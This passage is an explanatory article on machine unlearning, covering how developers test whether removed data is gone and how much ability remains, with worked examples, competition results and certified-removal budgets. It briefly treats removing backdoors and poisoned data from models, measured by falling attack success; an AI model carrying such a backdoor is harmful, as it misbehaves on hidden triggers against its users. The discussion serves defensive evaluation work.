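# Checking that a model still performs after unlearning, and retraining it when it does not

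## Removing data from a trained model and checking what is left

Machine unlearning changes a trained AI model so that it no longer shows the influence of chosen training data or knowledge. Developers use it when a model has learned from something it should not have, such as a paper on pathogens, examples an attacker planted, a patient's record, or a copyrighted novel.

Deleting a file from the training data does not change a model already trained on it. During training, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's parameters (the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output) in response to each example, so each example's contribution is mixed with those of all the others. *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (Mercuri, Khraishi and colleagues, 2022) makes this point about the European "right to be forgotten". An organisation can erase a person's record from its databases, but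 any model it has already trained on that record retains the information.

Taking the unwanted data out of the training set and training a new model from scratch on the rest is sure to work, but it is slow and expensive. Mercuri and colleagues wrote in 2022 that training a modern deep-learning model could take several weeks and millions of dollars. A developer might accept that once, but deletion requests come in one after another. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025), Yu, He and colleagues consider even a second pass over a small fraction of the remaining data prohibitive for large language models.

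Methods that use less compute therefore adjust the existing model. Because the same parameters serve many purposes, an adjustment that removes one thing can damage another. Such damage to wanted abilities is called collateral loss, so an unlearned model needs two tests, one to check whether the unwanted material is gone and one to check whether the model still does its job.

### Exact and approximate removal

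The forget set is the data whose influence the developer wants to remove. The retain set is the data whose influence should stay. In principle this is the rest of the training set, but in practice it is often a sample of that data or a substitute for it.

Exact unlearning removes data by retraining all or part of the model, so that the forget set plays no role in the final version. The procedure must produce models with the same probability distribution as retraining on the retain set alone. The definition uses distributions because training usually starts from random numbers and takes the examples in random order, so two runs on identical data give slightly different models. Partial retraining needs preparation. In SISA, one of the schemes that Mercuri and colleagues review, the developer splits the data into shards before training, trains a separate model on each shard and combines the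 models' predictions. To delete a record, the developer retrains only the model whose shard held it, but accuracy falls as the number of shards grows.

Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing model without guaranteeing that the result matches one retrained without the data. Nearly all unlearning work on large language models is approximate, so evidence that it worked has to come from tests.

Those tests need known-good data, meaning examples that the developer believes are free of the unwanted material, that represent the intended use, and that are not used in unlearning or any later repair. The model's score on these examples is its retained performance. The retain set is a poor substitute because many methods train on it during unlearning, which inflates their scores. A random sample of the original data is not always suitable either. *Deep Unlearn* (Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues,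 2024), which compares 18 unlearning methods on image models, uses test data from the same distribution as the training data. This is sound in its experiments, where the forget set is a random tenth of ordinary images. But if an attacker has tampered with the whole collection, test data chosen this way will include tampered examples.

### Three aims, and what counts as performing well

When developers remove hazardous knowledge, they want the model to fail at a whole subject. The usual test is WMDP (Li, Pan and colleagues, *The WMDP Benchmark*, 2024), a set of expert-written multiple-choice questions on knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. For a current example, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) uses papers from the dangerous fields as the forget set and Wikipedia text as the retain set. It measures forgetting by accuracy on WMDP and retained ability by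 accuracy on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of general knowledge across 57 subjects. If unlearning succeeds, the model scores low on WMDP and as well as before on MMLU.

Poisoned data are planted examples or accidental errors that train a model to behave badly. A typical case is a backdoor, where a hidden trigger in the input causes the bad behavior. *Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence* (2026) notes that evaluators look for a drop in the attack's success rate without a drop in overall performance. Whether the model can reproduce the poisoned examples matters little here.

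After personal or copyrighted data are removed, the model should behave like one that was never trained on them. Evaluators often check this with a membership inference attack, a statistical test that guesses from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training set. The model does not have to fail on the removed record, because a model never trained on a patient's file may still predict that patient's diagnosis correctly after learning from thousands of similar patients.

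In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) attribute much confusion in the field to mixing two aims, which they call "untraining" and "unlearning". They give the example of a training set of shapes from which the developer removes one star and two circles (the forget set). A model retrained without those three examples still classifies the two circles correctly because many other circles remain, but it misclassifies the star because few other stars remain. Untraining aims for this result, which is what a privacy request requires. Unlearning means removing the concepts of circles and stars, so it must also affect examples outside the forget set. Removing hazardous knowledge requires unlearning, as does removing the effects of poisoned data when the developer has found only some of that data.

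The choice of test depends on why the data was removed. A membership inference attack might detect none of the forget set in a model that can still explain a dangerous subject well. The attack tests for privacy, so passing it doesn't show that the model is safe.

### Four methods in brief

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training on the forget set, raising the model's error on those examples instead of lowering it. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, found that using it on its own soon reduces a language model's general ability to zero and its output to gibberish, because it keeps changing the model at full strength even for examples the model has already unlearned. Cadet and colleagues found it weak on image models too. Across nine combinations of model and dataset, it never reached their best-performing group for closeness to a retrained model.

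*TOFU* (2024), a benchmark built on invented author biographies, includes a baseline called gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. Negative preference optimization (NPO), proposed by Zhang and colleagues, reduces the update from each forget-set example as the model's probability of producing it falls relative to the original model's. In theory, this makes the model collapse exponentially more slowly. Developers commonly add training on the retain set to NPO as well.

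Li and colleagues introduced representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which changes the model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer. RMU steers the activations for forget-set text towards a fixed random direction while keeping those for retain-set text close to the original model's. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) describes RMU as lowering scores on the WMDP biology questions without much harm to MMLU scores. What RMU protects depends on what the retain set covers.

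### Checking and deciding

Whatever the method, the developer can follow the same procedure.

1. Record a baseline. The developer saves a copy of the original model, scores it on the forgetting test and on the known-good data, and fixes the results that an acceptable model must reach.
2. Unlearn, on a second copy.
3. Test forgetting, with tests that suit the aim.
4. Test retained performance on the known-good data, under the same conditions as the baseline.
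5. Decide: accept the model, repair it with further training on retained data, roll back to the saved copy and try again, or retrain.

A developer has to set the thresholds before seeing the scores, since otherwise they can always choose thresholds that pass. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a survey by Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), includes this requirement in its rule for a pass. The rule also requires that little influence of the target remains, that the model retains sufficient ability, and that behaviour outside the target changes only to a limited extent. If any test is missing, the claim of removal is unsupported, however good the other scores are.

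*Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) reports that a model can pass tests of its output while recoverable traces of the removed data remain in its internal representations, so output tests alone can overstate success. *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) examines models after exact removal and finds that the signals an evaluator watches can differ little between the original and the retrained model. When they do, a test based on those signals cannot confirm even a perfect deletion.

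Small losses in performance add up as deletion requests keep arriving, but comparing each new version with a freshly retrained model would require the retraining that unlearning is meant to avoid. Mercuri and colleagues instead propose that, after each deletion, the developer compare the current model's test score with that of the last fully retrained model and scale the difference by a factor estimated at that retraining. If the result exceeds a preset tolerance (their example for accuracy is 2%), the developer retrains in full.

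Suppose a garden-supply firm trains a chatbot on 10,000 documents, 300 of which come from an old pesticide handbook that explains how to make a product now banned. For the two tests, the firm writes 200 four-option questions about the banned product and sets aside 2,000 ordinary gardening questions as known-good data. It will accept a model only if it scores at most 30% on the banned product, where guessing gives 25%, and at least 87% on gardening. The 87% is the firm's pass mark, the lowest retained performance it will accept.

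| Model | Banned product | Gardening | Outcome | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 90% | Baseline | Save a copy |
| Version A | 27% | 88% | Forgotten, ability kept | Accept |
| Version B | 26% | 71% | Forgotten, ability lost | Repair, then repeat both tests |
| Version C | 74% | 90% | Not forgotten, ability kept | Roll back and unlearn more strongly |
| Version D | 61% | 70% | Not forgotten, ability lost | Roll back and change method, or retrain |

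A firm that tested only gardening would ship version C, although the original model does just as well on that test, and one that tested only for the banned product would ship version B. Zhang and colleagues give an extreme example of the second mistake, a model that forgets very well because it answers "I don't know" to everything. After version B is repaired, it needs both tests again, because further training can restore what unlearning removed. Version D lost some of its gardening ability without forgetting the product, and pushing the same method harder would probably reduce that ability further.

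### The original or a retrained model as the reference

All the losses in the table are measured against the original model. This comparison is easy to make because the original already exists, and it shows what users will lose. It does not show whether the original model had the lost abilities only because of the data that was removed.

Suppose the garden firm retrains on the 9,700 remaining documents, and the new model scores 85% on gardening and 40% on the banned product. It fails both of the firm's thresholds, although the handbook's removal is perfect, because the handbook also taught some sound gardening and the other documents contain some of the relevant chemistry. Version A, which passed, scores 88% on gardening because it kept ability that apparently came from the handbook, and 27% on the product because it lost chemistry that it could have learned elsewhere. Version A is still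 a success if the firm acted because the product is dangerous, but both differences from the retrained model count against it if the firm acted because the handbook's publisher demanded removal.

Yoon, Jun and No (2026) build a general argument on this difference in *Position*. They would reserve the term "machine unlearning" for removing a precisely specified forget set, and would call the removal successful only if the model is at least approximately indistinguishable from one retrained without that set. They class gradient ascent and NPO as suppression of outputs, and RMU as obfuscation of internal representations. None of these methods guarantees a match with a retrained model. In their most telling example, a developer trains a model, without permission, on mathematical reasoning written by another company's model, and must later remove that data. Making the model refuse the questions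 in the dataset is easy, but if the data made the model better at mathematics in general, a model trained without it would be worse at mathematics, and the unlearned model should be too. On this view, some of the loss that a developer would call collateral is a correct result of the removal.

They answer several objections. One is that nobody can retrain a frontier model for each test. They reply that a developer can instead rerun only the training stage that used the data, do a smaller-scale retraining study, or use a saved checkpoint from before the data came in, as long as it states which substitute it used. Another objection is that a retrained model may still give the forbidden answer because it learned it from other sources. They reply that forbidding the answer is then a matter of policy, with its own tests. This seems right for deletion requests, but it gives less guidance to a developer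 worried about weapons, since the retrained model may still have the knowledge that developer wants removed.

Researchers still do not agree on terms. Yoon and colleagues use "unlearning" for the narrow task, which Triantafillou and colleagues call "untraining". Triantafillou and colleagues use "unlearning" for the broad task. Both groups ask researchers to say which problem they are solving and to measure against a reference that fits it. For the broad task, Triantafillou and colleagues propose a model retrained without any example of the unwanted behaviour, including examples missing from the forget set.

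*Bounding Retraining Equivalence and the Deletion Floor in Materials Machine Unlearning* (Polat, Kurban and colleagues, 2026) used a simple linear method to predict the formation energy of crystals, and for 200 records compared several ways of deleting just that one. The original model's error on the deleted record was typically 0.93 times that of a model retrained without it, so there was almost nothing to remove. Gradient ascent drove the error to 3.08 times the retrained model's and raised the error on test data by 8.3%. It would rank as the most thorough method if judged by the deleted record alone, but the comparison with the retrained model shows that it overshot and harmed other predictions needlessly. Deleting one record from some 35,000 is an easy case, though, and large forget sets may not behave this way.

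A retrained model is an imperfect standard for judging unlearning, because its scores vary from one training run to the next. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) describes language models retrained more than once without the same facts. Scores on individual facts shifted between runs by up to 0.93 nats at the 90th percentile (one nat is a factor of about 2.7 in probability). A difference between an unlearned model and a retrained one therefore means little if it is smaller than the difference between two retrained models.

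Yu and colleagues found that the effect of unlearning can depend on the order in which a model saw its training data. They trained language models on the same four datasets in four different orders, then applied identical unlearning to each. The fall in accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, varied by over 20% with the order. For a simplified linear model, they prove that gradient ascent makes two models trained in different orders diverge exponentially, so they cannot both match the same retrained model. The proof covers methods that use only the forget set, not those that also use retained data. It is a reason not to promise that such methods will always match a retrained model, but a weaker reason not to use that model to measure how far they fall short.

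The purpose of unlearning largely determines which reference model to compare against. For a deletion request, the reference should be a model retrained without the deleted data, or a declared substitute. The same applies to poisoned data if the developer has found all of the poison, since retraining on a partly cleaned dataset teaches the model the unwanted behavior again. For hazardous knowledge in a large language model, nobody can list every document that contributed, and Triantafillou and colleagues point out that the forget set may never have been in the training data. The developer then usually has only the original model to compare with, and has to choose known-good data on which the dangerous material did not help the model.

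## How the pass mark for retained performance is set

The garden firm's pass mark was an absolute score of at least 87% on gardening questions, on which the original model scored 90%. An absolute mark suits a developer who knows what level of service users need. A developer can also set the mark relative to another model. A retention ratio is the unlearned model's score divided by the original's, so version A, which scored 88%, has a ratio of 98%. For a deletion request, the developer may prefer to limit how far the score can differ from that of a model retrained without the forget set. The firm's retrained model scored 85%, so if the limit were 2 points in either direction, version A would fail because its score is 3 points higher.

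A pass mark set as a ratio needs a fixed baseline, such as the original model or the last fully retrained one. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) point out in *SoK*, a survey of unlearning for language models, that a 3% loss at each deletion request compounds to about 45% after 20 requests. If the pass mark allowed a 3% loss, a developer who compared each version only with the one before it would pass all 20.

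The developer must also choose whether to set one minimum for the average score across all tasks or a separate minimum for each task. The average can stay high even if the model loses one ability completely.

### Averages and harmonic means

*TOFU*, the benchmark of invented author biographies, has a widely used utility score that combines nine numbers. They come from three sets of questions at increasing distance from the removed material: other invented authors (the retain set), real authors, and facts about the world. Each set yields three measures:

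- Probability is how likely the model is to give the correct answer, adjusted for the answer's length. For real authors and world facts, it is the correct option's share of the probability among the options offered.
- ROUGE-L recall is the share of the correct answer's wording that appears, in the same order, in the model's own answer.
- The truth ratio divides the average probability of several wrong answers by the probability of a reworded correct one. The score uses one minus this ratio, with a minimum of zero.

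*Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) still uses this score and describes it as the harmonic mean of the nine measures. A harmonic mean is the number of values divided by the sum of their reciprocals, so very low values pull it down sharply. Suppose all nine measures start at 0.8 and one falls.

| The one measure falls to | Ordinary mean of all nine | Harmonic mean of all nine |
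|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (no fall) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.6 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| 0.4 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| 0.1 | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| 0 | 0.71 | 0 |

If the developer requires 90% of the original's combined score, the pass mark is 0.72. An ordinary mean would let a model pass after one measure had fallen from 0.8 to 0.08, whereas a harmonic mean would fail the model if that measure fell below 0.4. This still allows a model to lose half its score on one measure. The harmonic mean also gives most weight to the measures that were lowest to begin with, which may not cover the tasks that users care about.

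Some researchers combine utility with other scores. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) takes the harmonic mean of TOFU's utility score and a fluency score, then the harmonic mean of that result and a forgetting score. The final score is useful for ranking methods, but it cannot serve as a pass mark for retained performance, because a model with 0.9 for forgetting and 0.6 for utility gets the same 0.72 as a model with 0.6 for forgetting and 0.9 for utility.

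In TOFU, the original model must first be trained on the invented authors, and Ren and colleagues note that this extra training on a small dataset already lowers its scores on the real questions. This makes it hard to isolate the loss caused by unlearning, and a retention ratio measured from the lowered score may overstate how much performance the unlearned model retained.

### The bar in SemEval-2025 Task 4

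*SemEval-2025 Task 4* (Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which 24 teams wrote code to remove documents from language models. The organisers had trained two models, with 7 billion and 1 billion parameters, to memorise short stories, invented biographies with details such as phone numbers, and real biographies from Wikipedia. Each team's code had to remove half of the documents and preserve the rest. The organisers ran the code on documents they had kept private.

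The final score was the ordinary mean of three numbers. The first was a "task aggregate", the harmonic mean of 12 scores for forgetting some documents and remembering others. The second was a privacy score, which was highest when a membership inference attack did no better than chance. The third was accuracy on MMLU.

The organisers knew that a method such as gradient ascent could do well on forgetting or privacy by wrecking the model. They therefore required entries in the 7B track to score above 0.371 on MMLU, which they stated as 75% of the starting score of 0.494. Team SHA256 had a final score of 0.711, but the organisers excluded it because its model scored only 0.275 on MMLU, so AILS-NTUA won with 0.706.

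Without the pass mark, averaging would have put SHA256 first. MMLU questions have four options, so random guessing scores about 0.25. A model that lost all the general knowledge MMLU can detect would drop from 0.494 to 0.25, which lowers a mean of three numbers by only 0.08. *SHA256 at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (Agrawal and Huang, 2025), the team's own account, reports results for standard methods. Gradient ascent got a final score of 0.394 with a task aggregate of zero and MMLU of 0.269, while NPO kept MMLU at 0.463 but got a final score of 0.188. On the final score alone, gradient ascent would have beaten the team that came fourth.

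The 75% figure also makes the bar sound stricter than it was, because it counts the points a model gets by guessing. A better measure is the share of the above-chance score that survives:

(unlearned score − chance) ÷ (original score − chance)

At the pass mark, this is (0.371 − 0.25) ÷ (0.494 − 0.25), or 0.50, so a model could lose half of its measurable general knowledge and still pass.

| 7B model | Final score | MMLU | Share of original score | Share of above-chance score |
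|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 0.494 | 100% | 100% |
| Mr. Snuffleupagus (4th) | 0.376 | 0.485 | 98% | 96% |
| ZJUKLAB (2nd) | 0.487 | 0.471 | 95% | 91% |
| AILS-NTUA (1st) | 0.706 | 0.443 | 90% | 79% |
| The bar | – | 0.371 | 75% | 50% |
| SHA256 (excluded) | 0.711 | 0.275 | 56% | 10% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.394 | 0.269 | 54% | 8% |
| Random guessing | – | 0.25 | 51% | 0% |

To protect 75% of the above-chance score, the organisers would have needed a pass mark of 0.433, which the winner would have cleared by one point. Ramakrishna and colleagues mention reports that even the winner's model produced garbage in response to certain prompts.

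A floor on MMLU protects only what MMLU tests. The team Mr. Snuffleupagus had the best MMLU score of the top five, but its model answered only 17% of the questions about invented people's personal details in the documents it was supposed to remember. This reduced the harmonic mean used in the task aggregate, which was 0.387 for the team. A developer who cared about those records, or about boundary questions (the harmless questions closest to the removed subject), would still need a separate floor for each.

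Most entries finished above the MMLU threshold. Ramakrishna and colleagues suspect that teams deliberately tuned their methods to stop unlearning before the score fell below it. Once a threshold is public, developers have reason to accept any performance loss it allows.

SHA256 seems to have misjudged where it stood against the pass mark. In Agrawal and Huang's trials on the public documents, updating the same early layers of the model left MMLU at 0.410, well above the pass mark. They think the method overfitted when the organisers ran it on a private set about twice as large, so a trial run is a poor substitute for testing the final model. They also measured the original model's MMLU at 0.509, while the organisers measured 0.494. This 1.5-point difference probably comes from how each of them ran the test, and it is larger than some of the margins that researchers use to accept or reject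 a method.

The 1B track had no pass mark because the original model already scored close to chance on MMLU. The top five teams all scored between 0.242 and 0.250. SHA256 came second, and Agrawal and Huang report that its unlearned model kept 88% of its baseline MMLU accuracy. But the baseline was about 0.27, so a model that guessed at random would have kept 93%. MMLU therefore could not measure retained ability in this model. The organisers would have needed an easier test on which the original model did well.

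Measuring from chance can also change which methods pass when hazardous knowledge is removed. *TULIP* (2026) proposes a method that picks a different layer of the model to edit for each input. The original model scored 0.589 on MMLU. After the removal of biological knowledge, it scored 0.482 with gradient difference, 0.512 with RMU and 0.528 with TULIP's method. All three would pass if the bar were 75% of the original score. If the bar were 75% of the original's above-chance score, a model would need 0.504 to pass, and gradient difference would fail. The paper describes its result as preserving accuracy, although MMLU fell by 6 points. Without a mark set in advance, readers have to decide whether that is acceptable.

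### Scoring against a retrained model

Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, report on a competition at the NeurIPS conference in 2023 that had no accuracy floor at all. Nearly 1,200 teams tried to remove some people's photographs from a model that estimates age from faces. The only hard limit was on running time, roughly a fifth of the time needed to retrain. Accuracy entered through multiplication:

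final score = F × (RA of unlearned model ÷ RA of retrained model) × (TA of unlearned model ÷ TA of retrained model)

F, the forgetting score, is higher when the outputs of unlearned and retrained models on the removed photographs are harder to tell apart. RA is accuracy on the retain set and TA is accuracy on test data. If a method brings both accuracies down to 90% of the retrained model's, it keeps 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, of its forgetting score. Multiplication is safer than SemEval's averaging because a total collapse in accuracy would ruin the final score. But a higher forgetting score can still make up for a moderate loss of accuracy. In this example, it would need to be 23% higher. One leading entry reset 99% of the weights in most of the model's layers before retraining it on the retain set. It had the best forgetting score of all the methods compared and the largest accuracy penalty.

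The formula treats the retrained model's performance as a level to reach, so a model that exceeds it gets a small bonus. Triantafillou and colleagues also describe an alternative, the "average gap", which averages the absolute differences from the retrained model in accuracy on the forget, retain and test sets. Under that rule, excess accuracy counts against the model just as a shortfall does, which suits a deletion request but not the removal of hazardous knowledge.

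Both rules use accuracy over all images. One age group was by far the most common in this dataset, so a model could get much worse at the rarer groups with little effect on its score. Some methods lost more accuracy on the retain set than on test data, while others lost more on test data. With separate floors, a developer could have seen which kind of damage each method did.

### A gate with no tolerance

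In *Do Influence-Derived Data Perturbations Enable Machine Unlearning?*, Wu, Kambimbi and colleagues (2026) wrote down separate floors, which they call gates, before the comparison. They tested whether slightly altered training images could help an image model keep its accuracy during unlearning, with ordinary training on the retained images as the control. To pass, the new method had to match the control's forgetting to within 0.25 points, show no fall in accuracy on either retained or test images, improve accuracy on at least one of the two, and be no further from the retrained model on a privacy measure than the control was.

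In the first run, the gate rejected the method, which had raised test accuracy by 0.03 points and lowered retain accuracy by 0.0178 points. That fall amounts to 8 of the 45,000 retained images.

Wu and colleagues were strict because the altered images took about a minute of extra computation to prepare, so the new method had to show a benefit. However, a rule that allows no fall at all is an unreliable test of whether a model is still good enough. If two methods are equally good, chance alone will put the new one behind on a given measure about half the time. The method passed the same test in one of three runs, each with a different starting model and forget set. In the first run, it failed because retain accuracy fell slightly. In another, it raised retain accuracy by 1.36 points, 76 times the size of that fall, but failed on the privacy measure.

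An absolute floor can be just as arbitrary for scores close to it. For a different use of the altered images, Wu and colleagues required test accuracy of at least 93.5%. AMUN, an established method they used for comparison, scored 93.47% in the first run, so it would have missed the floor by about 3 images in 10,000.

### How precisely a test can measure a loss

Test questions are a sample of what users might ask, so a score is an estimate. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error is √(p(1 − p) ÷ n), and the 95% margin of error is about twice that. For a model that gets half the questions right, the margin is about 10 points with 100 questions and 0.8 points with the roughly 14,000 in MMLU. A developer with 100 questions therefore cannot enforce a limit of 3 points. SHA256's model missed the pass mark on MMLU by nearly 10 points, so sampling error cannot explain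 its exclusion.

A developer can get more from the same questions by comparing the two models question by question. On most questions both models are right or both are wrong, and only the rest carry information about a change. Let b be the number that the original got right and the unlearned model got wrong, and c the number for which the reverse is true. The loss is (b − c) ÷ n, and its standard error is

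√(b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n) ÷ n

Version A fell from 90% to 88% on the firm's 2,000 gardening questions. If it lost 70 correct answers and gained 30, the 2-point loss has a standard error of 0.50 points. The standard error would have been 0.99 points if the firm had given the two models different sets of 2,000 questions. Pairing, or giving both models the same questions, therefore cuts the error by about half here, the same reduction as using four times as many questions.

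The lack of a statistically significant fall in score does not show that a model is unharmed, though developers commonly treat it as if it does. Small tests are more likely to miss a real loss, so this practice makes it easier for a damaged model to pass on a small test. Suppose that, on a test of 100 questions, a model gets 8 wrong that it got right before unlearning, and 3 right that it got wrong before. The fall of 5 points is not statistically significant, but the true loss could easily be 10 points.

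Non-inferiority testing reverses the burden of proof by requiring the developer to show that the model has not lost too much performance. Medical researchers use it to show that a new drug is not much worse than an existing one. The developer first sets a margin, which is the largest acceptable loss in performance, then adds 1.645 standard errors to the measured loss to get an upper limit with 95% confidence. The model passes only if this limit is below the margin. A small test makes the model less likely to pass, because its larger standard error raises the limit.

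The margin for lost performance depends on how much a wrong answer harms users, so statistics alone cannot determine it. It also has to be wide enough for the available questions to show whether the model is within it.

### When every test must pass

Setting a separate floor for each task protects every task, but it also makes rejecting a sound model more likely. If a sound model has a 5% chance of failing each test, and the tests are independent, it has about a 40% chance of failing at least one of 10 tests. With a floor for each of MMLU's 57 subjects, that chance rises to about 95%. Real tasks overlap, so the true figures would be somewhat lower.

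Without floors for individual tasks, the overall score could again hide a collapse on one of them. The developer can instead set a narrow margin for the overall score, which is based on many questions, and wider margins for individual tasks, which have few. The wide margins will miss small losses on single tasks but catch large ones. If a task is too important for a wide margin, the developer has to write more questions for it.

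### Variation between runs

Everything so far applies to one finished model. A developer who wants to approve a method for repeated use must also know how much its results vary from run to run. Using more test questions will not measure this variation.

Researchers often run an unlearning method several times on the same trained model. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limitation of Evaluating Machine Unlearning*, show why this is not enough. They trained an image model 11 times, changing only the random seed (the number that fixes the initial parameters and the order of the data), and applied unlearning to each of the 11 models. They compared this with 11 unlearning runs on a single model. The total variance of a score has two parts:

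total variance = variance between trained models + average variance between unlearning runs on the same model

Repeated runs on one model can measure only the variation that comes from randomness in the method. Two of the methods Lanyon and colleagues tested involve no randomness, so repeated runs show no variation, but these two methods' accuracy varied more across the 11 trained models than that of the other methods. They made only one such comparison for each dataset and method, and they used a small image model, so the size of the effect elsewhere is uncertain.

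Accuracy sometimes varies less than this. In the NeurIPS competition's analysis, retain and test accuracy varied less between runs than the forgetting score did. On one TOFU task in *TULIP*, the standard deviation over three runs was at most 0.01 for every method's utility score, but 0.41 for one method's forgetting score. A method may therefore reliably keep the model's abilities but only sometimes remove the target.

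Training 11 copies of a large language model is not feasible, but the developer can repeat the unlearning from several saved checkpoints or on several forget sets. The developer should always test the exact model that users will receive.

### A decision worked through

Suppose the garden firm's 2,000 questions cover ten topics, with 200 questions each. Before unlearning, the firm writes down two rules. The 95% upper limit on the loss must be under 3 points overall, which matches its old mark of 87%, and under 10 points on each topic.

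The firm now has two candidates, Version A, which is the model described above, and Version E. Both lost 70 answers and gained 30 overall. Version A's worst topic is lawn care, where it lost 11 answers and gained 3, but Version E lost 27 and gained 3 in pest control.

| Version | Test | Measured loss | Upper limit | Margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | All gardening | 2.0 points | 2.8 points | 3 points | Pass |
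| A | Lawn care (worst topic) | 4.0 points | 7.0 points | 10 points | Pass |
| E | All gardening | 2.0 points | 2.8 points | 3 points | Pass |
| E | Pest control (worst topic) | 12.0 points | 16.3 points | 10 points | Fail |

The firm accepts version A, provided it also passes the forgetting test, and sends version E for repair. With only the old mark of 87%, the firm would have accepted both, since both score 88%.

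The new overall rule is slightly stricter than the old mark. With the same amount of disagreement between the models, a version that scored 87.5% would have an upper limit of 3.3 points and fail. A version would need to score about 87.8% for the firm to be confident that the true loss is under 3 points. If the firm had written only 200 questions in total, version A's upper limit would have been 4.6 points, and the firm could not have accepted a good model.

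### Whose tests should decide

Ren and colleagues argue that the pass mark should be based on the internal performance tests that every developer of a large language model already runs before a release, rather than on public unlearning benchmarks. They would accept unlearning only if the results on those internal tests remain stable, because the utility scores in unlearning benchmarks may not match what the developer expects of the model in use.

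The argument is strong for deciding whether to release a particular model. Internal tests cover the tasks that the developer's customers pay for, and designers of unlearning methods would find it harder to tune against a private test than against SemEval's published bar. As a similar precaution, the organisers of the NeurIPS competition hid details of their scoring and ranked the final entries on a fresh split of the data.

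People outside the company cannot compare results from a developer's internal tests. Two developers might each report stable performance after using different questions and margins, and "stable" could mean a loss of half a point or of five. A developer also has an incentive to choose tests that its model will pass. Researchers comparing methods need common tests or another way to make the methods comparable, such as mixing each unlearned model with the original until all retain the same ability. A developer that relies on internal tests can reduce the problem by publishing its margins, the number of questions behind them, and the scores of the original and unlearned models on at least one public test.

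## What mathematical guarantees say about accuracy and retraining

The pass marks in the previous section lead to retraining only after a test finds damage. Certified unlearning methods include a proof that the unlearned model is statistically close to a retrained one, and some also require retraining once the proof no longer holds. That requirement covers only how well the model has forgotten the data, so accuracy needs a separate limit.

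### Certified removal and its budget

*Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) gives such a rule for linear models, which give each input feature a weight and add up the results. Training searches for the weights w* that minimise the total loss, which is the error summed over all n examples plus a penalty of strength λ on large weights. The loss must be convex, or bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point.

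At that point the slopes contributed by the individual examples and the penalty cancel out. Deleting an example upsets the balance by Δ, the slope it contributed, and moves the lowest point. The method estimates the new position by dividing Δ by the curvature of the remaining loss, a matrix H known as the Hessian:

new weights = w* + H⁻¹Δ

If the bowl is exactly quadratic, as in least-squares regression, this single step lands on the retrained model. In logistic regression, a standard method for sorting items into two classes, it misses slightly. The slope that remains where the step lands is the gradient residual, which is zero only at the retrained model. For one deletion, its size is at most

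4γC² ÷ (λ²(n − 1))

where C limits the slope that any one example's error can contribute and γ limits how quickly the curvature changes.

Even a tiny residual can reveal the deleted record. Suppose only one customer ever used a certain word. A model trained without this customer's message gives the word a weight of exactly zero, so any other weight shows that the message was in the training data. Guo and colleagues hide the residual with noise that the developer adds during the original training. A random vector b, drawn with standard deviation σ, tilts the bowl-shaped training loss and shifts its lowest point. If the update leaves the model slightly off target, the model is still at the exact lowest point for a slightly different b. If the noise is large compared with the residual, an observer cannot tell which b the developer drew.

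The resulting guarantee has two parameters, ε and δ. For any set T of possible models,

P(unlearned model is in T) ≤ e^ε × P(retrained model is in T) + δ

and the same holds with the two models swapped. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, no outcome is more than about 2.7 times as likely under one procedure as under the other, apart from a slack of 1 in 10,000. An observer who began with even odds on whether the developer had ever trained on the record could become about 73% sure, at most, by inspecting the model.

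Each deletion adds its residual bound to a running total, β. The noise can hide only so much, so the developer retrains on the remaining data, with fresh noise, as soon as

β > σε ÷ c, where c = √(2 ln(1.5 ÷ δ))

Suppose the garden firm also has a logistic-regression model that picks out complaints, trained on 100,000 customer messages. If the firm scales each message's features to a length of at most 1, then C = 1 and γ = 0.25. With λ = 0.01, each deletion uses at most 0.1 units of the budget. With σ = 10, ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, c is 4.39 and the budget is 2.28. The firm can therefore delete 22 messages, but must retrain at the 23rd request.

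| Change to the settings | Cost per deletion | Budget | Deletions before retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 2.28 | 22 |
| Double the noise (σ = 20) | 0.1 | 4.56 | 45 |
| Double the weight penalty (λ = 0.02) | 0.025 | 2.28 | 91 |
| Halve ε to 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.14 | 11 |
| Compute each cost from the data (average 0.001) | 0.001 | 2.28 | 2,280 |

The last row uses a second bound from the same paper, which the developer calculates from the actual data at each deletion. In a test on handwritten digits, this bound was several orders of magnitude below the worst-case bound, and the true residual was much smaller still, so the rule often forces retraining earlier than necessary. The worst-case bound grows with the square of the batch size, so deleting five messages together would count for 2.5 against the firm's budget and exhaust it at once.

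Raising σ or λ far enough lowers accuracy, even before anyone has asked for a deletion. On a million photographs of scenes, an ordinary classifier scored 88.6%, while a version that could handle over 10,000 deletions before retraining scored 83.3%. Removal took less than 1/250 of the computation of retraining. A retention ratio that used the second model as its baseline would leave out the 5.3-point loss. Both classifiers were only a final linear layer on top of an image network trained on public photographs that nobody needed to delete.

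### Deletion capacity

Nothing in the retraining rule refers to accuracy. Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues (2021), in *Remember What You Want to Forget*, put accuracy at the centre by defining deletion capacity, the largest number of deletions m for which

expected (test loss after the most damaging m deletions − best possible test loss) ≤ 0.01

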